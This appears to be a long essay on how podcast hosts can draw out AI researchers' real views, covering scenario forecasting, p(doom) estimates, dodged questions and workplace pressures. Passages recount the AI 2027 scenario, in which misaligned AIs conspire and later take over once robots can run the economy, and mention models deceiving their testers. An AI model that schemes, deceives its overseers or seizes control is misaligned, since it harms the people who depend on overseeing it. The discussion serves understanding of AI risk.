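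Next Patel asked how a million AIs could learn to work together within months, when people had needed thousands of years to develop institutions such as companies. Kokotajlo asked how much longer he thought it would take, and Patel guessed five years. Kokotajlo replied that for AIs thinking 50 times as fast as people, five years would be like 250. He thought that was more than enough, but conceded that the step might take 18 months instead of the roughly six in the scenario.

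Patel and Kokotajlo differed most over what superintelligence could do in the physical world. Patel argued against the idea that it would soon invent nanobots, since inventors usually depend on accidents and on progress in unrelated industries. Kokotajlo was happy to give up the nanobots because the ending of his scenario didn't depend on them. In that scenario, AIs with bad goals can't safely turn on humans while humans still maintain their computers, so the important date is when robots can keep the economy going without humans.

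Kokotajlo asked Patel to estimate that date, supposing that superintelligence existed in early 2028 and the US president wanted to deploy it quickly. Patel said maybe 2040, though he would need to work through the numbers. The guests expected it to take about a year. They based this on the Second World War, when American car factories took about three years to switch to producing a bomber an hour, and assumed superintelligence could do something similar three times as fast. Patel objected that humanoid robots are more complicated than bombers, and Alexander answered that modern car factories are more sophisticated too.

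The argument about nanobots had become a disagreement over a step that matters to the story, with estimates of about one year and twelve years. Kokotajlo said they agreed on "the core model" and differed on how fast it would run. A guest, rather than the host, asked the question, so a host who wants guests to commit themselves should probably be ready to do the same.

But Patel's date would only delay the takeover, which has a separate cause in the scenario. In mid-2027 the leading company finds inconclusive evidence that its AIs have the wrong goals. In one version the company goes back to a safer model, and in the other it patches over the problem and carries on. Patel argued that conspiring AIs would get caught, because someone would isolate one of them and find its story inconsistent. Kokotajlo said that this more or less happens in the scenario. He and Patel could both expect warning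 signs and still disagree about whether the people running a company racing against China would act on them.

Patel later raised a more general problem by comparing the scenario to a hash function, a calculation in which a tiny change to the input gives a completely different result. He argued that if changing one step leads to a very different outcome, a government shouldn't take drastic action that makes sense in only one scenario. Alexander and Kokotajlo agreed. A host can test for this sensitivity by changing one step at a time and asking whether the ending stays the same, as it did when Kokotajlo dropped the nanobots.

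### Whether explaining changes minds

People who have to explain how something works may find that they understand it less well than they thought. Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested how this affects political opinions. They asked Americans about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then had them explain step by step how a policy would produce its effects. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who instead listed reasons for their position didn't become more moderate.

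Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the experiments with about a thousand people in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021). As before, explaining the policies made people think they understood them less, but it didn't make their positions more moderate. So asking researchers for a scenario may not soften extreme views.

The finding that replicated is enough for an interviewer looking for cruxes, who doesn't have to change anyone's mind. When a guest notices a gap in their explanation, that gap is a good subject for the next question. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who have usually thought about their subject far more than the participants had thought about carbon trading. The replications also give interviewers reason not to expect a sceptic or a pessimist to soften their position just because they couldn't explain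 a step.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Scenarios also have a disadvantage, because describing an event in more detail can make it seem more probable. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained one way this happens in their *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description calls up a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for one description and *s*(B) is the support for the alternative, then

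judged probability of A = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Breaking a description into parts usually increases its total support, because people think of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 3 for researcher B and "no catastrophe" has 97, which gives B's usual 3%. A host then asks separately about an AI that escapes and copies itself, an AI-run army that turns on its owners, and every other kind of catastrophe. If each of these has a support of 2, the total is 6, and B's estimate nearly doubles to 6 / (6 + 97), or about 5.8%, without any new evidence.

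The host could also break down the good outcomes. If B considers tests that catch the dangerous model, companies that slow down in time and AI that turns out to be harmless, the support for "no catastrophe" might rise from 97 to 150. The estimate would then be 6 / 156, or about 3.8%. A host who asks only for routes to disaster, or only for ways to avoid it, will push the answer in one direction. Some of the change may still be justified, since B may have forgotten an important route.

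A single story can also mislead people by making an outcome seem more probable. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters thought a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was more probable than a break in relations for any reason. It can't be more probable, because the second possibility includes the first. The invasion made it easier to imagine why relations would end.

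*AI 2027* has many such steps. If a scenario has ten and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8^10). A listener who finds every step believable may conclude that the whole story is likely, which *AI 2027* doesn't claim. Alexander told Patel that the usual fate of such a forecast is "being totally humiliated", and that he saw only about a 20% chance of things moving as fast as they do in the scenario. According to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, he was by then arguing that AGI could arrive by 2029.

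The 11% covers only one route to the ending, and there may be others. After asking for one scenario, a host should ask what else could lead to the same ending, and how likely that ending is by any route.

### The dispute over p(doom)

Patel discussed *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Alexander for about an hour and a half before learning how worried they were. Kokotajlo then mentioned that his p(doom) was "sort of infamously high, like 70%". Patel replied, "Oh, wait, really?" and wondered whether he should have asked at the beginning. Alexander's p(doom) was about 20%.

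This is a strong argument for asking for numbers. The two men had worked on the same story and defended it together, and nothing in their account of 2027 had shown that they were 50 points apart. Giving numbers also led them to explain why they differed. Kokotajlo thought too many things had to go right. Countries had to slow down enough to make AI safe without letting a rival win, and then powerful people had to agree to share control. Alexander wasn't convinced that ordinary training would fail to produce something like an aligned AI. He also thought AI might help solve alignment before people lost control of AI, though he had no idea which would come first.

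The main objection to p(doom) is that it leaves "doom" undefined. Alexander immediately added that his 20% left out oligarchy, and that many of the futures in the other 80% were very bad. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, showed how much the definition matters in a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in that time. If a host had asked only for his p(doom), Christiano could have honestly answered 20% or 46%.

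Forecasters can usually justify a probability by pointing to how often similar events have happened or by relying on a well-tested theory. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that neither exists for human extinction by AI, so a number makes a guess look more scientific than it is. That is a good reason for governments not to treat someone's 10% as a measurement, but a weaker reason for interviewers not to ask for a probability. An interviewer wants to know what the guest thinks, and a number expresses the guest's guess more clearly than "a significant risk" does.

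Researchers can also give a number for show. Someone whose estimate is "infamous" has given it many times, and an audience may treat it as a sign of which side they are on. A host learns little by asking for the estimate and moving on. It becomes useful when the host specifies the outcome and period it covers, as fixed questionnaires do, and then asks what would make the researcher halve it.

### Christiano's numbers in 2023 and 2026

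Christiano has given Patel estimates three years apart, so we can check whether he changed his mind for the reasons he had said he would. In October 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. Christiano put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but warned that he had worked out these figures months earlier and hadn't revisited them.

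Patel asked what they consisted of. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that AI would be smart enough to replace human workers within roughly four years, and another 50% chance that companies could use it without a lot of tedious work to fit it into each job. He then noticed that this breakdown would imply about 60% by 2040, not 40%. He said he had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection, and that "all these numbers are pretty made up."

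The exercise was still useful because it showed that Christiano's 40% was a rough impression, and that his doubts were about how clever a model has to be and how hard it would be to put to work. Patel also asked what evidence would change his estimate. Christiano said he would revise it each time he saw what a larger model could do, and that he would learn a lot from how fast the economic value of AI was growing.

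By November 2026 Christiano was far more worried. Opening his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. By takeover he meant AI systems being in charge, with people no more able to stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they didn't slow down.

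The lectures show how claims without numbers can be misread. Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" in a takeover, and the subtitle of Wells's article turned this into "AI will probably kill most of us". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%, even though the phrase suggests a higher one. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States but accounts for only about a fifth of deaths.

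Numbers can also be misreported. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to the Hinton Lectures and says it assumes AI companies take no precautions. But the article deserves little weight, because it says the lectures ended on 13 November, while the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* says they ended on 11 November.

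Christiano's reasons for changing his mind fit what he had said in 2023, which was that new models' abilities would change his view. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR. His other indicator was less clear, since Patel also asked him why revenue growth was slowing.

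The estimates are hard to compare because the 15% was about what AI could do by 2030, while the 10% is about AI taking control within a year. The 15% is better compared with the one in three chance of superintelligence, although superintelligence may be a lower bar than building a Dyson sphere. Spread evenly over the roughly six years to 2030, 15% is less than 3% a year, so on this rough measure the chance for the coming year has risen more than tenfold.

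His view of how dangerous such AI would be seems to have changed less. If only a superintelligent AI could take over within the year, a 10% risk of takeover and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply that a superintelligence would have about a 30% chance of taking over. The true figure must be higher, because the one in three assumes that developers don't slow down, and he put the risk well above 10% in that case. In 2023 he put the overall chance of takeover at 22%. A host could separate the two changes by asking him how likely a takeover would be if superintelligence arrived next year, and how likely if it didn't arrive until 2040.

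## Whether returning to a dodged question works

Christiano gave Patel numbers even when he thought they were made up, but other guests dodge. A *dodge* is a reply that doesn't answer the question, whether the guest refuses, changes the subject or stays vague. The host then has to decide whether to ask again. People dodge for different reasons, and a follow-up that suits one reason can be useless for another.

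Suppose a host asks a researcher at an AI company how likely its next model is to deceive the people testing it. The researcher replies that the company takes testing very seriously. The table lists four possible reasons for this reply and a follow-up for each.

| Why the researcher dodged | What the host can do | What the host might say |
|---|---|---|
| They aren't allowed to say | Ask what they can say | "Leaving your company out of it, how likely is this for any model that capable?" |
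| They don't know | Ask for a range, or what would settle it | "Is it closer to 1% or 30%? What test would tell you?" |
| They won't concede the point | Move on | "Let's suppose a model did deceive its testers. What would happen next?" |
| They misread the question | Rephrase it | "I meant how the model behaves, not how hard you look." |

The reply sounds the same in all four cases, so the host may have to ask whether the researcher can't say or doesn't know. A second question like this takes only a few seconds, but it's much less obvious that a fifth is worth asking.

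Moving on from a dodged question can still help a host find the crux of a disagreement. A guest who won't say how likely deception is may be willing to say how bad it would be, and the host needs both answers. But the host may miss the crux by not returning to the question, since the point a guest refuses to concede may be the one their view rests on.

### Why politicians don't answer

No known experiment has tried these follow-ups on AI researchers, but psychologists have studied politicians' dodges for decades. Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published a classification of them in 1993, and Bull counted at least 35 types in The Psychologist's *Slippery politicians?* (2003). Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock and John Major most often made a political point instead of answering, according to LSE's *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May*. Theresa May's habits were more distinctive, and Bull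 reports in University of York's *Theresa May* (2019) that 43% of her evasive responses ignored the question and 26% answered her own version of it.

Bull measures how often people give the information a question asks for, which he calls their reply rate.

| Who answered | Who asked | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Princess Diana, Monica Lewinsky and the au pair Louise Woodward | Television interviewers | 79% |
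| Party leaders in the 2001 British election | Members of the public | 73% |
| The same party leaders | Professional interviewers | 47% |
| Four British political leaders in 33 earlier interviews | Professional interviewers | 46% |
| Theresa May in the 2017 election | Professional interviewers | 27% |

Bull thinks much of this is due to the questions. People tend to equivocate when every possible answer would have bad consequences, as when a friend asks whether they like an awful present. In 2001 the broadcaster David Dimbleby asked Tony Blair whether he was ashamed of British railways. Saying yes would have condemned his own government and saying no would have been hard to believe, so Blair said he wasn't proud of them. When an audience member asked why the railways were in such a bad state, Blair answered directly that they had lacked investment for years.

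In the six election programmes Bull analysed, 58% of the professional interviewers' questions put the politician in a bind like this, compared with 19% of the public's. The politicians may also have tried harder with voters, whose support they needed. But The Psychologist article still reports a strong correlation (0.76) between binds and equivocation for the professionals' questions alone.

Asking an AI researcher "Is your company being reckless?" would put them in the same position as Blair, and repeating the question wouldn't help. A host could instead ask what a reckless company would do differently. The researcher can answer that without accusing anyone, and listeners can compare the answer with what the company does. Bull also suggests that a hard question might have more impact in a gentle interview, because the politician isn't expecting it, but he didn't test this.

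### Asking again

The sociologist Steven Clayman studied more than 100 British and American news interviews. His examples in *Answers and evasions* (2001) show that a persistent interviewer can at least find out exactly what someone won't say. In one, an interviewer on the American programme *60 Minutes* asked John Deutch, the deputy defence secretary, about reports that chemical weapons had harmed US troops in the Gulf War. Deutch said there had been no widespread use of them. The interviewer asked if there had been any use at all, and Deutch denied any "offensive use" by Iraqi troops. The interviewer then asked about accidental exposure, and Deutch denied that it was widespread. When asked about exposure of any kind, he cited a study that had found no confirmation of widespread use.

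Each of Deutch's replies sounded like a denial, but by the end listeners could tell that he wouldn't rule out some exposure. Clayman notes that the programme seems to have edited the exchange to sharpen it. When an AI researcher says that tests found no *significant* deception, an interviewer can use the same follow-up and repeat the question without the adjective.

Returning to a dodged question sometimes gets only an uninformative answer. In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, a journalist asked Dan Quayle what he would do first if he suddenly had to take over as president. Quayle said he would pray and then talk to the president's staff, and he moved on to his qualifications. The journalist later asked what he would do next, and Quayle said it wouldn't be proper to discuss a hypothetical in detail. Another journalist, Tom Brokaw, gave up his own question to object that this hypothetical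 was the reason they were all there. When Quayle started on his qualifications again, Brokaw shook his head. Quayle then said he would call in the cabinet and the president's advisers, talk to them and work with them.

Quayle dodged the question the first time, openly refused to answer it the second time, and the third time gave an answer that added almost nothing to his first. Perhaps he had no better plan to describe, which is useful to know about a possible president. It would be just as useful to know this about a researcher who says their company has a plan for dangerous models.

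An interviewer can also mistake a slow answer for a dodge. Clayman describes a British politician who was asked about the attractions of making unemployed people work for their benefits, and who spent three sentences criticising the existing system before he got to the advantages. Researchers often need to give background too, and a podcast host has time to let them finish.

People who openly refuse to answer usually blame something other than themselves, such as research that hasn't been done yet, a lack of time, or a general policy of not commenting on such matters. Clayman considers such a policy the least hostile reason to give, and it also discourages further questions by suggesting they would be pointless. A plain "I don't know" is easier to follow up. When a guest on an American news programme said he didn't know who was being arrested in South Africa, the interviewer explained that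 she didn't want names, only what kind of people they were.

*Pursuing answers to questions in broadcast journalism* (Romaniuk, 2013) identifies three features of attempts to get a proper answer, and that follow-up has all three. People can recognise it as another attempt, it fits what the guest has just said, and it holds the guest responsible for not having answered. A host who just repeats the question does only part of this.

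### What listeners notice

A dodge does less harm if listeners notice it, but they often don't. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute video of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but the moderator's question was about health care for some viewers and illegal drug use for others. Afterwards, viewers had to pick the question he had been asked from four options.

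Among viewers who saw the speaker answer the question he was asked, 85% remembered it, compared with 45% of those who saw him dodge it. Most of those who misremembered it after the dodge thought the moderator had asked about health care. Whether viewers remembered a dodged question depended heavily on what they were trying to do. Without special instructions, 39% remembered it. That fell to 25%, no better than guessing, among viewers told to think about whether they liked the speakers, and rose to 69% among those told to watch whether the speakers answered their questions.

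In another experiment, the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker still talked about health care. This time 70% of listeners remembered the question, and listeners rated him lower than when he answered properly (2.75 against 3.46 on a six-point scale of trust, liking, honesty and ability). When he dodged the question about drugs, they rated him about as highly as when he answered properly. So dodges work best when they stay close to the subject, such as responding to a question about deception by talking about testing.

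The best remedy was to keep the question on the screen while the speaker answered, which raised the share of viewers who remembered it after a dodge from 39% to 88%. A podcast host can do something similar by saying, "I asked how likely it is, and you've told me how you test for it." Rogers and Norton didn't test spoken reminders. They also measured whether people remembered the question, not whether they noticed the dodge, but someone who has forgotten the question can't tell whether the guest answered it.

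In one experiment, viewers rated a speaker lower when he answered the right question with pauses and "um"s than when he fluently answered the wrong one (2.78 against 3.24). This should worry anyone looking for cruxes, because a researcher who is working out on air what their view rests on will probably stumble too, while one with a rehearsed answer won't. A host can partly correct for this by telling listeners when a hesitant answer was a good one.

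### Finding dodges by machine

Computer scientists have begun to train programs to spot evasive answers. The first dataset for this, published in 2024, contains about 3,400 questions to US presidents and their answers. Readers labelled each answer as a clear reply, a clear non-reply or something in between. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applied the same scheme to 3,574 answers by five Romanian presidents.

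Three of the scheme's nine finer labels cover clear non-replies, in which someone declines to answer, claims not to know, or asks for clarification. These match three of the reasons in the table of follow-ups. A guest who won't concede a point is harder to identify, and their answer usually falls among the ambivalent ones, which may be partial, too general, implied, off the subject, or unrelated to the question.

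In 2026 the creators of the English dataset ran a competition for programs that apply these labels. They scored the programs by *macro-F1*. For each label, precision is the share of the program's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the program finds. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If there are sixteen refusals and a program flags ten answers as refusals, eight of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

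*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best program scored 0.89 on the three broad labels but only 0.68 on the nine finer ones. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), by the third-placed team, gives the median score on the broad labels as 0.72. On the Romanian answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 and 0.67 when given only a few examples. Newer models may well do better, but people also disagree about the finer labels. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) notes that all three readers chose different labels for 33 of 308 English test answers. Ștefan and Nisioi found that their readers agreed almost perfectly on who was claiming ignorance, but much less on who was deflecting.

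These programs could still be useful for podcast transcripts, where they would only need to flag answers for the host to check. Wiblin recorded his conversation with Nanda in two sessions four days apart. A host who does that could run the first transcript through a program, read the flagged answers, and return to the important ones in the second session.

It would probably make more mistakes on a podcast than in the competition, because it would have learned from presidents. Ștefan and Nisioi also discarded about a third of their original material because it contained several questions at once, and podcast hosts often ask questions that way.

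### Jensen Huang on selling chips to China

In the 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, Patel and Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for 37 and a half minutes about whether Nvidia should sell AI chips to China. Patel said he wasn't sure but liked to play devil's advocate. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and was holding it back while American companies fixed them. Patel asked whether it would threaten the United States if Chinese labs had the chips to train and run a similar model.

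Huang replied that China already had plenty of chips, energy and researchers. After they had argued for a while about the quality of Chinese chips, Patel asked how it could be good for a Chinese lab to get such a model first, even if it ran on Nvidia's hardware. "It's not good," Huang said. He thought the United States should prevent it by staying ahead and by talking to China about how people use AI.

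Huang gave his most informative answer later, after Patel had offered to change the subject and Huang had said he was enjoying it. Patel had noticed an apparent contradiction between Huang's claims that Nvidia would win in China because its chips were much better and that Chinese labs would do the same things without them. Huang said that people without a better choice take the only one they have. Patel replied that better chips mean more computing power, which means better models. Huang first said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, but then added, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the United States would gain more from having the world's developers build on American technology.

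Until then, Huang had mostly argued that the sales would make little difference to what China could do, but now he was saying they were worthwhile even if they did make a difference. Proving that China is short of chips would therefore not be enough to change his mind. Patel would have missed this if he had moved on when he first offered to.

Patel then asked Huang to leave the benefits aside and acknowledge that helping China build such models was a potential cost. Huang answered that "the potential cost" was losing the second-largest market in the world. Clayman describes the same trick in an interview with Arthur Scargill, a British union leader. The interviewer asked Scargill about the difference between his Marxism and a rival's communism. Scargill began "The difference is" and said that the press called him a Marxist but he didn't call himself one.

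By this point, Patel was asking for a concession more than for information, since Huang had already said that a Chinese lead would be bad and that the chips would add computing power. Huang had also said that nobody wanted to sell China everything and that the United States should always have the best chips. Patel could have done better by asking which chips Huang would refuse to sell, and what a Chinese model would have to do before he stopped selling the rest.

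Patel didn't follow up on a more important dodge earlier in the interview. He said the fundamental question was whether AI is different from other technologies, and at the same time asked whether the United States should try to stop China from getting dangerous abilities first. Huang said he wanted the United States to be ahead, which didn't answer the fundamental question. Patel then asked how selling chips would achieve that.

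The crux may well have been whether AI is an ordinary technology. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that in the first half of the interview Huang gave no sign of seeing Nvidia as more than an ordinary hardware business, though an exceptionally large, fast-growing and profitable one. During the argument about China, Huang said that Patel's reasoning would apply equally to memory chips or electricity. If AI is that ordinary, losing a huge market matters more than the risk of cyberattacks. Patel compared AI to enriched uranium, and someone who expects it to become that dangerous would reach the opposite conclusion.

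Huang runs a company that profits from the sales, and he isn't a risk researcher. Admitting the downside would have helped people who want to ban the sales, and a denial would have been hard to believe, so he was in much the same position as Blair. Researchers with less to lose may concede a point sooner. But persistence has worked on another executive, Amodei, who gave Patel his slowest plausible timeline for AI revenue.

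### Ilya Sutskever's refusal

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel (2025) that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought researchers had to find a way for models to learn more efficiently, as humans do. When Patel asked how that might work, Sutskever said he had ideas, but that it was no longer possible to discuss all such ideas freely (The Decoder, 2025).

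Patel joked that nobody listened to the podcast and changed the subject. Sutskever's reason for refusing applied to any interviewer, so asking again would probably have achieved nothing. He had also given a useful answer while refusing, that people's ability to learn this way proves it's possible.

Patel could still have asked about the idea without asking Sutskever to reveal it. Sutskever might have been willing to say how confident he was in it, what result would show that it had failed, or how long he thought other companies would need to discover it. The answers would matter to anyone worried about AI risk, because a new way of learning could make AI much more capable quite suddenly.

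The refusal suggests that Sutskever thought his idea was valuable enough to protect, but it isn't evidence of whether the idea is right. Some listeners may have misunderstood what he said. The Decoder later added a clarification from him that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing. A host can invite such clarifications by asking a guest a week later whether they would change any answers.

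### When to stop asking

Patel's persistence with Huang annoyed some listeners. *Dwarkesh, Lex, & Ezra*, a blog post about three podcast hosts, criticizes him for spending nearly 40 minutes trying to get Huang to say that giving China more computing power was dangerous. The blogger prefers Ezra Klein, a journalist who, like Wiblin, almost never makes the same objection twice. When a guest can't defend a claim, Klein lets the audience see that and moves on to subjects the guest can discuss well. The blogger thinks a podcast should bring out knowledge that only the guest can offer, and doesn't count a concession forced by the host as such knowledge.

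This is a strong objection to asking Huang whether he acknowledged a downside, since listeners would have learned little from hearing him say yes. But it doesn't apply to Patel's question about the apparent contradiction, which brought out part of Huang's reasoning that he hadn't offered when the argument began.

The argument for returning to a dodged question is that listeners learn something from a visible refusal. Clayman points out that when an interviewer objects to an evasive reply, the audience notices the evasion too. The mock debate experiments suggest that many people would otherwise miss it. Klein relies on listeners to notice for themselves, which is reasonable when a guest says something plainly wrong, but less so when the guest smoothly answers a related question instead.

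One or two follow-ups are enough to make a refusal visible. Clayman notes that audiences tend to assume that someone who avoids a question has something to hide, but a researcher who declines to give a probability may simply not have one. The host can prevent this misunderstanding by getting the guest to explain the refusal before moving on.

An interviewer can persist without being hostile. For *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (2013), Laurence Alison and colleagues studied 418 video recordings of British police interviews with terrorism suspects. They rated how far the officers showed empathy, adapted to what the suspect said, and respected the suspect's right to choose whether to talk. Suspects engaged more with officers who did these things, and the interviews produced more useful information. Even a little hostile or overbearing behaviour was associated with less information.

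The researchers observed real interviews and didn't assign officers to different methods, so the link may partly exist because it's easier to be patient with a suspect who is talking. Terrorism suspects also have far more to lose than podcast guests. But the success of officers with good rapport supports telling a guest that they are free not to answer, and then asking what makes the question difficult. It doesn't support avoiding hard questions, because those officers were still asking about serious crimes.

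## How audiences, employers and editing affect what guests say

A guest is answering to listeners, colleagues and often an employer, as well as to the host. Worrying about any of them can make the guest perform instead of answering candidly, whatever technique the host uses. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify yourself to others *accountability*. It can make people think harder or just make them defensive, depending on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

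### Doubts before positions

Philip Tetlock studied how audiences affect what people say long before his institute asked forecasters about AI. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed that nobody could trace their answers to them. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant on tape. The researchers told some of this second group that the other participant was consistently liberal, told others that the participant was consistently conservative, and gave the remainder no description.

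About half the people in each group had five minutes to write down their thoughts before they rated the policies, and the others wrote theirs afterwards. Trained scorers judged how complex the thoughts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would get a 1. Someone who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would get a 3, and explaining how the two sides fit together could earn a 5. The position scores in the table also run from 1 to 7, and a higher score means more liberal opinions.

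| Whom people expected to talk to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, expecting to talk to someone whose views they didn't know raised their complexity score by about half a point. It lowered the score by a quarter of a point when they took a position first. The first group seemed to be anticipating objections from different sides, while the second seemed to be collecting reasons why it was right. The researchers had promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, so people probably weren't just hiding their doubts from the person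 they expected to meet.

People who knew the other person's views moved towards those views, but only if they had written their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that these people had tried to imagine how the other person saw the issue and had adopted some of that view. The researchers had thought the shift might be automatic and happen whether or not people had written their thoughts first.

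Such a change may not last. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt their audience's position and return to their own when the audience has gone. A host can look for these shifts by comparing what a guest told a worried audience with what they told a sceptical one a few weeks later.

The experiment suggests asking for doubts before asking for a position. A host could ask researcher B for the best reasons to think that tests would miss a dangerous model, and only then ask how likely the tests are to work. The host should keep their own view quiet until B has answered, because the host is part of the audience and B may adjust the answer to suit them. Patel's method of opening with his own view does the opposite. That matters less with someone like Yudkowsky, who had held his position for years and wasn't going to move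 towards Patel's.

The same order can backfire when guests know what listeners think. A guest on AXRP can guess that most of the audience takes AI risk seriously, and time to think let people in the experiment drift towards the views of a known audience. A host who mainly wants an undistorted number should therefore ask for it early and expect the reasons that follow to be more one-sided. Anonymity isn't a complete solution either. People who believed they were anonymous wrote simpler thoughts than those preparing for a stranger, so anonymous surveys may collect honest estimates that respondents haven't thought about very hard.

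Most researchers have already published their position before they are interviewed. Tetlock told Government Executive that people need to feel free of pressure to justify what they have said or done before. Wiblin eased that pressure on Nanda by asking what he had been wrong about four years earlier, because the question treated changing his mind as normal. A hostile host could easily increase the pressure. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An employee defending a company's safety plan to a sceptical host is in a similar position.

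The study had only about 40 people in each of its eight groups, and even the most thoughtful group averaged 2.05, well short of the score for seeing two sides. The result may also fail to replicate, as did the finding that explaining policies makes people more moderate. A host can easily change the order of questions, though, and socially anxious people reacted more strongly, thinking in more complex ways before committing themselves to an unknown audience and in simpler ways when defending a position to a conservative. Asking for doubts first may therefore help nervous guests the most.

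### Before and after leaving a lab

A guest's employer is also an audience, and the guest knows its views very well. People often assume that researchers say what they think once they leave their employer, and two resignations in the autumn of 2026 look like good tests of that assumption.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

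Coxon's statement shows what he thought when he resigned, but he could have formed that view that month or two years earlier. To conclude that leaving made him more candid, one would have to know what he said about the same questions while he worked there, and whether he believed something different from what he said.

David Robinson left OpenAI at the beginning of October after three and a half years. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his resignation, he led the drafting of the company's current policy on dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. Those documents state the company's position, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which Robinson may or may not have worked on, is typical of their tone. In it, the company writes that it had "prioritized safety as an inherent part of the system" from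 the outset.

When Robinson resigned, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI relied on trial and error, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were getting bigger as AI became more capable. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he considered his former colleagues smart and well-intentioned, but thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

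The essay is far more critical than the company's reports, but Robinson's new freedom doesn't explain the whole difference. He also wrote the essay for himself and the reports for OpenAI. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since a company can care about safety from the start and still discover many problems by trial and error.

His beliefs had changed too. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes an interview in which Robinson told Ezra Klein that he joined OpenAI sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the people predicting catastrophe. After three years there, he could no longer be sure that the arguments for catastrophe were wrong. If a host had interviewed him in his first few months, he might have given a much more reassuring account and believed it.

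Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is better evidence that people hold views before they announce them. Leike, who led its work on alignment, wrote on leaving that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). If a host had asked him a few months earlier whether OpenAI had the right priorities, he would already have had a strong opinion, whether or not he felt free to give it.

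Employees also have to guess what they are allowed to say. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information around the time Robinson left. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, objected that OpenAI hadn't explained what kind of information could justify the dismissals. Staff who don't know where the limit is will probably avoid even some permitted topics on a podcast.

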